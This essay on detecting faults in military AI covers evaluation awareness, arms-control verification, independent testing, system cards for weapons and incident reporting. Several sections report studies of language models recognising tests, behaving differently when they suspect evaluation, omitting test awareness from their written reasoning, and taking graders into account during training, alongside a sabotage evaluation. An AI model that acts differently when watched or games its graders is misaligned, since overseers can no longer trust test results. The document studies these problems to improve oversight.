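An army could adapt the method to software that proposes targets. Testers would train one copy of the model on the information that graders reward finding many targets while commanders want caution, and train the other on the reverse. They would then count how often each copy flagged a doubtful case. Testers would need permission to retrain the model, and a supplier that offers it only through the cloud may not give it.

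### Behaviour that changes under test

A model can pick up signs of a test from an unrealistic map, an overly convenient tool or an unusually dramatic task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tried to remove such signs. They tested whether four models from Anthropic and OpenAI would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in an AI company.

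The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. To judge whether their simulations were realistic, they had their simulator imitate tasks from records of the institute's own staff using a coding assistant. Most models did no better than chance at telling the imitations from the real records, and the best was right 62 per cent of the time. But models could still recognise many of the sabotage tests, often because the tasks were more sensitive than everyday work.

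Armies would share that problem, and more realistic scenery would not solve it. They can base a simulated patrol on records of real patrols, but they have few records of missile attacks on a city. Souly and colleagues point out that a simulation may still be a fair guide to a model's behaviour if the model would also treat the real event as a possible test. That argument is reasonable, but air-defence software that treated a real attack as an exercise could itself be dangerous.

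Developers often look for test awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a new language model, compares this count in safety tests with the count in ordinary use. If the model mentions tests much more often during the safety tests, those tests are probably unrealistic. But the report warns that the absence of such mentions is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested.

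The British results support this warning. When the models could reason before answering, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3 per cent of cases, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 per cent. But when the researchers asked directly, the Opus model was at least as good as Sonnet at recognising tests, and slightly better in some comparisons. A developer who looked only at the mentions would have thought the Opus model much less aware of tests than Sonnet.

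Whether a model recognizes a test also matters less than whether it then behaves differently. Testers can check this by changing a feature that may reveal the test while keeping the task the same. Suppose the target-proposing software flags 90 of 100 doubtful cases on the usual exercise map but only 55 of the same cases on an unfamiliar one. The map clearly affects the result, but the testers would still have to find out whether the software treats the usual map as a sign of an exercise or just has more trouble reading the new one.

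No simulation can rule out that a model misbehaves only when it is very confident that the situation is real. After fielding, an army can check whether the software flags the same share of doubtful cases in real use as it did in tests. By then, though, the software's mistakes may already have contributed to attacks.

### How much an explanation proves

Goussac and Liivoja point out in a Lieber Institute post that reviewers struggle to assess a system without an explanation of how it reaches its output. But reviewers cannot always rely on the explanations they get.

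The easiest explanation to get from a language model is the reasoning it writes before its answer. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared what six freely available models wrote with their internal activity. They recorded each model's activity as it read 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two kinds of prompt as a probe, a simple measure of whether the model's activity looked more like its response to a test or to real use.

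Given a random real conversation and a random question from a test of honesty, the probe identified the test question more than 70 per cent of the time at the best point in every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's written answers gave no sign that the model had noticed a test. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

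The probe is itself far from perfect evidence. It may partly have detected that honesty questions differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style. Choosing the point in each model where the probe worked best also inflates the result. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially pushed several models' internal activity towards the "test" side, the models wrote more about being tested, so the probe had probably found something relevant. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), another study of open models, also rejects the idea that one measure can capture this awareness.

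Højmark and colleagues cite similar evidence from Anthropic. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have missed these cases.

Li and colleagues found that models broke fewer legal rules when they had to reason step by step before recommending an action. An army might therefore require written reasoning to get better decisions, even if the text is an unreliable record of why the model decided as it did.

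A probe or written reasoning is most valuable when it gives testers an idea they can check. If the robot boat's internal activity suggests that it is responding to ship size, engineers can have a larger ship pass in the simulator. If the boat stays with the supply ship, they have ruled out one rival goal, though there may be others.

### From language models to fielded weapons

These experiments are most relevant to military software built on language models. Drinkall lists several such American projects, including Thunderforge, which Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft began in March 2025 to help commanders draft plans and compare courses of action. Even for these projects, the evidence is indirect, because the armed forces may retrain a model, connect it to secret data and give it different instructions. Jensen and colleagues say that anyone using such a system should test it as configured,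 because it may behave differently from the general model.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about a missile or drone that uses a small image recogniser, which probably cannot represent a grader or tell that it is being tested. But the recogniser can easily learn a shortcut, and the rule that turns its output into an attack can contain a specification error. Testers of these weapons would do better to spend their time on varied images and combinations of circumstances than on methods developed for language models.

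Weapons that keep learning in use are even harder to test. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) think it almost certain that such weapons could not go through the testing that armed forces need before fielding.

There is very little public evidence about how often fielded weapons have any of these faults. Outsiders know about Patriot's errors mainly because it shot down friendly aircraft and Hawley later wrote about the tests. For most target recognisers, and for systems such as Lavender, armed forces have not published the test conditions, the number of independent trials or the results. Simulations that measure how often a commercial chatbot chooses to bomb a hospital cannot replace this missing evidence.

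## How the regimes compare as ways of finding faults

Armed forces publish little about their tests, so faults in their weapons often become known through outsiders or accidents. The ICRC tested the Raufoss bullet by firing it into soap, deminers counted unexploded M85 submunitions in Lebanon, and the Patriot missile system's errors became widely known only after it had killed allied airmen. How easily a fault can be found depends partly on what the rule for that weapon requires and who may check it.

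| Regime | What the rule depends on | Who checks | Main evidence | Can outsiders test? | Does field experience reach the checkers? | What can follow if they find a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 reviews | Process, with a test of likely effects | The state's own reviewers | Planned use, test reports | Only if they can get the weapon | In a few states | Changes, limits or rejection |
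| Laser protocol | Design | Each state | Design papers, beam measurements | Only if they can get the laser | No set procedure | No set procedure |
| Amended Protocol II on mines | Performance, plus some design rules | Each state | Its own test results | In principle, with thousands of mines | Through governments' yearly reports | Consultations |
| Ottawa mine ban | Design (what sets the mine off) | Each state and campaigners | Fuzes, markings, casualties | Yes | Yes, every year | Clarification, then possibly a fact-finding mission |
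| Cluster munitions convention | Design | Each state and campaigners | Opened shells, duds | Yes | Yes, every year | Clarification |
| US reviews of cyber tools | Process | Military lawyers | The unit's description, any tests | No | Mainly when the tool changes | Changes or rejection |
| US directive on autonomy (would cover Patriot) | Process and performance | Testers, lawyers, senior officials | Tests, training records | No | The directive requires monitoring | Correction and retesting |
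| Chemical Weapons Convention | Purpose and quantity of chemicals | International inspectors | Declarations, site visits, samples | Inspectors can | Yes | Loss of treaty rights, referral to the UN |

### Where the regimes agree and differ

Except under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states mostly check their own weapons. So the government that wants a weapon usually also decides how to test it and how much to tell others.

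Rules about design are the easiest to apply, because anyone with a shell can open it and count the bomblets. Rules about performance are closer to the harm people want to prevent, but checking them can take thousands of trials. A duty to follow a process, such as holding a review, can cover any weapon, including one with faults that nobody has imagined. But a state can complete the process and still field a weapon with a known fault, as the Army did when it took Patriot to war after operational tests had shown the system misclassifying objects.

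The regimes also differ in how much evidence they receive after a weapon enters service. Deminers and hospitals send the mine and cluster munition campaigns new evidence every year, while national reviewers may receive none. In a 2016 paper, the campaign group Article 36 found no evidence that states had followed the ICRC's recommendation to reopen reviews when new facts emerged from the field, or that reviews had kept problem weapons out of service. Most reviews are secret, so either could have happened without the group knowing.

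Mines and bomblets leave evidence that outsiders can examine, but the records that could explain a software mistake are on the armed forces' own computers.

### What inspectors can find

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate. States declare their chemical weapons and certain factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the sites, take samples and watch the destruction of stockpiles. A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a short-notice inspection, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

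These inspectors mainly look for things that a government knows about and may be hiding. After Syria joined the convention in 2013, for example, they repeatedly found gaps in its declarations. But a government may know no more about an alignment failure than the inspector does. A navy could hand over every document about the robot boat, and none would record that the boat had learned to guard the largest vessel.

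An inspector of military AI would therefore have to run tests as well as check declarations. Testing would require access to the software, and a government could reasonably fear that an enemy would obtain and study it. Such inspections are unlikely soon, especially since some states oppose even sharing source code or training data.

### Why some campaigns won bans

Political scientists who compare disarmament campaigns usually look at how campaigners described a weapon, which allies they recruited and where governments negotiated. Blinding lasers and mines were well suited to campaigns. People already dreaded blindness, and photographs of amputees showed what mines do. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC, whose support often decides whether a weapon gets international attention, took up both issues. Governments then found a workable forum for each issue, the CCW for lasers and Canada's separate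 talks for mines.

Autonomous weapons are harder to campaign against. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and it causes no characteristic injury. The most common definition even covers landmines and missile interceptors, as Lundgren and Wood point out. The phrase "killer robots" is memorable but sounds like science fiction. The argument that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians may weaken as the machines improve.

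Some scholars therefore advise campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide whom to kill violates human dignity. They recommend seeking a duty of human control instead of a ban, and majority voting in the CCW. In 2020 they thought the campaign had too few supporters to leave the CCW, since a new norm typically needs the support of about a third of all states, including influential ones. Ninety-eight states now support a binding instrument, so the number of supporters is no longer the main obstacle, but Russia and the United States remain opposed.

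World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer Robots'* compares how long campaigners stayed in the CCW before moving elsewhere. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt. The campaign against autonomous weapons had stayed for two conference cycles when the article appeared, partly because the pandemic disrupted the talks, and has since stayed for a third.

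These explanations deal mainly with persuading governments to act on a harm, rather than with how anyone discovers it. Campaigners' own advice has a similar focus. Harvard Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide to campaigning in difficult times, covers messages, partnerships, targets and tactics.

The two subjects overlap in the evidence campaigners use. Before the mine ban, doctors and human rights groups published figures from field hospitals showing how widespread the injuries were, which the campaign could then use to press for a treaty. The argument from dignity needs no such research, because it applies equally to a weapon that never hits the wrong person. That makes it harder to refute with better technology, but the argument doesn't help an army find faults.

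A ban can also remove the need to look for hidden faults in the weapons that states give up. But the proposals discussed in Geneva would leave many autonomous weapons in use, along with software that only proposes targets, and someone would still have to find the faults in those.

### The 2026 summit on military AI

*Pathways to Action*, the outcome of a February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, calls for testing, legal reviews, audit trails and incident reporting, but it is not binding. The summit was the third on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series that the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023.

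RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that 85 states attended the summit and that 40, not including China or the United States, had endorsed its declaration three weeks later. The declaration left out a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, both of which an expert commission had recommended. The list of endorsing states in Spain's Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45, including Britain, France, Türkiye and Ukraine.

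### Independent test bodies

A supplier knows its product well but has an interest in selling it. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that states cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances about reliability, and that defence ministries should employ their own experts or use outside evaluators they trust.

In November 2025 Britain's Defence AI Centre launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena with a British company, Advai. It tests AI models against the defence ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security, which should make suppliers easier to compare. But a fixed benchmark is less likely to find faults that nobody expected, and suppliers may train their models to do well on it. The testers could reduce both problems by keeping some test cases secret and changing them often.

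The Pentagon's operational test office is an older precedent for independent testing, although recent cuts to it show that a government can weaken such an office when it wants weapons faster. Independent testers are most useful for finding specification errors and learned shortcuts, because they may not share the designers' assumptions. A tester who had never seen the tank recogniser's training pictures might try it on a farm road at harvest time simply because the army expected to fight there.

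Cost is a serious objection for small states, which may have few engineers able to test a complex model. Allies that buy the same system could share a test centre. Secrecy is easier to deal with, since testers can hold security clearances and work at a military site. The Patriot case shows that testers also need someone to act on their results, so an army could require the official who approves a weapon to answer each serious finding in writing.

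### Exchanging review methods

The GGE's December 2025 text encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. The A Coruña text goes a little further, suggesting that states share their methods for legal reviews and risk assessments and consider visiting one another's facilities.

Exchanges between states can reveal a fault only if they cover more than descriptions of review committees. The campaign group Article 36 observed that calls for openness had mostly concerned procedures, not the results of reviews. Practical cooperation can uncover faults. When the British Army tested its M85 bomblets at a Norwegian range, far more of them failed than commanders had assumed.

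States could begin by exchanging scenarios. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) offers scenarios for land, sea and air, covering both wars between states and civil wars. Each scenario comes with legal questions but no answers, and users can add their own weapon, military doctrine and law. The collection grew out of earlier research by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which found that states were not ready to agree on one reading of the law but were interested in practical ways to comply with it.

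UNODA lists four workshops based on these scenarios during the GGE's final session. Delegates at a workshop can discuss what a weapon should do, but discussion won't show how a trained system would behave. To expose the robot boat's fault, engineers would have to run its software through a scenario in a simulator. A scenario set in a busy strait would probably include a ship larger than the supply ship, even if the people who wrote it had never heard of the boat. Shared scenarios are a promising way to find goal misgeneralisation because the weapon's designers did not choose the conditions.

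Governments worry that such exchanges would reveal weaknesses to an enemy or trade secrets to a competitor. They can avoid much of this risk by sharing test scenarios while keeping most of the results secret. Each state could run the same scenarios itself and tell its allies only which ones had led it to change a weapon or its instructions. Even that would reveal something, so states may prefer to start with older systems.

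### A system card for weapons

AI companies often publish a system card with a new language model, describing how they tested it and what problems they found. A defence ministry could require a similar document for every version of a military AI system. The A Coruña text supports the main parts of this proposal, since it calls for documentation throughout a system's life and for linking each system to the uses it has been tested for.

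A card for the robot boat might contain these invented entries:

| Entry | Robot boat |
|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, trained in March |
| Approved use | Escorting one supply ship in open water |
| Tests | 350 simulated escorts by the manufacturer and 50 by the navy |
| Conditions tested | Day and night, calm and rough seas, hostile boats |
| Conditions not tested | Civilian traffic, narrow straits |
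| Features that never changed | The supply ship was always the largest vessel |
| Known problems | Sometimes loses the supply ship in heavy rain |

The entry about features that never changed is the most useful here, because a reviewer who read it could ask for a test with a larger ship, and a commander about to enter a strait could see that nobody had tested the boat there.

The tank recogniser's card should give results for each type of vehicle. A card in the same format for M85 ammunition would have shown British commanders which ground and propellant charges were used in the tests that produced the failure rate they relied on in Iraq.

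An army would have to classify most of the card, because an enemy could exploit the list of untested conditions. Allies could read a shorter version, and the public could at least learn that the card existed. An independent tester should write the sections on tests and known problems, because the engineers might leave out bad news, as the request to release new Patriot software did.

### Conditions in the purchase contract

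A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. Goussac and Boulanin, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, want ministries to turn broad principles such as reliability into testable requirements before inviting bids. These could include acceptable error rates and rules for documentation and testing. The contract could then require the supplier to provide evidence for the legal review and support new assessments as the system changes.

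The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI similarly called for standard contract language on independent testing, monitoring performance, and what the supplier must do if forces could not use a system in line with the department's ethical principles. Goussac and Boulanin say it is unclear how this guidance works when the department is in a hurry. Its Replicator programme, for example, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

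Giving testers a contractual right to retrain copies of the model could help expose a system that seeks its grader's approval. The contract could also give them the scoring rules used in training, which might reveal a specification error before anyone runs the system.

Companies object that long procedures do not suit their products. Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary committee that the AI industry measures product timelines in weeks or months. The US defence department similarly called for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to its use of AI in a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Hiebert.

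Goussac and Boulanin reply that clear requirements can save time. If a ministry publishes what it expects, companies can design for it from the start and avoid expensive changes, and there are fewer requests for documents on both sides. This argument is convincing for paperwork but less so for testing, which takes time however clear the requirements are. An evaluator bound to confidentiality could work at the supplier's offices to protect trade secrets.

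Ukraine shows how conditions of sale might work during a war. Its state-run Brave1 programme has an online market where military units can buy more than 1,000 products directly. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, though few details are public. A unit at the front has no time to negotiate test rights with each drone maker, but Brave1 could require makers to grant those rights in order to sell through the market.

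### Reporting and investigating incidents

Some faults will appear only in use, however thorough the testing. The A Coruña text recommends incident reporting, digital forensics and clear procedures for investigations after an operation. heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a hope that states might agree on a database of incidents involving military AI.

A database would be especially useful for finding rare faults. Suppose ten navies use the same robot boat, each sends it on 400 patrols a year, and it drifts towards a tanker on one patrol in 2,000. A single navy has about an 18 per cent chance of seeing this in a year, and a 2 per cent chance of seeing it twice or more. If they pool their reports, they have an 86 per cent chance of seeing it at least once and a 59 per cent chance of seeing it twice or more. The second report matters because an engineer could easily blame one odd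 patrol on the weather, but might suspect a fault after two that both involved large tankers.

Reports have to include near misses for this to work. Civil aviation is a good precedent. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report dangerous events, and the aviation regulator generally does not use their reports to punish honest mistakes. The Army board that recommended a reprimand for Patriot's tactical director may have taught other officers to expect blame, and operators who expect blame are likely to keep near misses to themselves.

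A report may also point to the wrong cause. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss was valuable because it examined the missile criteria, the transponder, the missing codes and the crew's training together. For a learned system, investigators would also need the exact software version and the data its sensors recorded, so an army has to start saving both before anything goes wrong.

Governments have strong reasons to keep incidents secret, because an enemy might learn from a report how to fool a weapon, or the report might become evidence of a war crime. An alliance could run the database on a classified network and remove the names of units and places. Evidence of a crime would still have to go to prosecutors, which may discourage some reports. But pilots' near misses rarely involve crimes, and many of the robot boat's near misses would not either.

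### Powers to suspend a system

Goussac and Boulanin find that many sets of military AI principles call for a way to disengage a system that malfunctions. This lets an operator stop one weapon, but a software fault may be in every copy, so someone must be able to stop them all. The A Coruña text does not propose such a power, although civil regulators have long had it. In March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, aviation authorities around the world grounded Boeing's 737 MAX. US airlines could not fly passengers in it again until late 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

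The military has a precedent too. After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without permission. The restriction protected other pilots, but it came only after three airmen had died.

Suspending a system can force people to find out what is wrong with it, although suspension alone does not reveal the fault. The robot boat's operators might switch off one boat, tow it home and send out another. But if the navy had to explain the first boat's behaviour before using the rest, engineers would have a reason to examine its records and try larger ships in the simulator. The power to suspend a system could therefore help with any kind of alignment failure that someone has already noticed.

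It matters who has the power to stop a project, because a programme manager may not want to stop one that is already late. Each major command in Britain's defence ministry has a senior officer for responsible AI, who makes sure the command has suitable policies and procedures. The ministry could let these officers suspend a system until independent testers have examined it.

Commanders could fairly object that a suspension might leave troops or cities without protection during an attack. An enemy might also stage incidents to get a weapon withdrawn. The officer should therefore be able to suspend one mode or software version, or use in one area, instead of the whole system. If the new tank recogniser keeps mistaking farm trailers for tanks, the army could return to the old version in farming districts and keep the new one in the desert. The old version would miss more disguised tanks, and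 the commander would have to accept that risk or have a person check each target.
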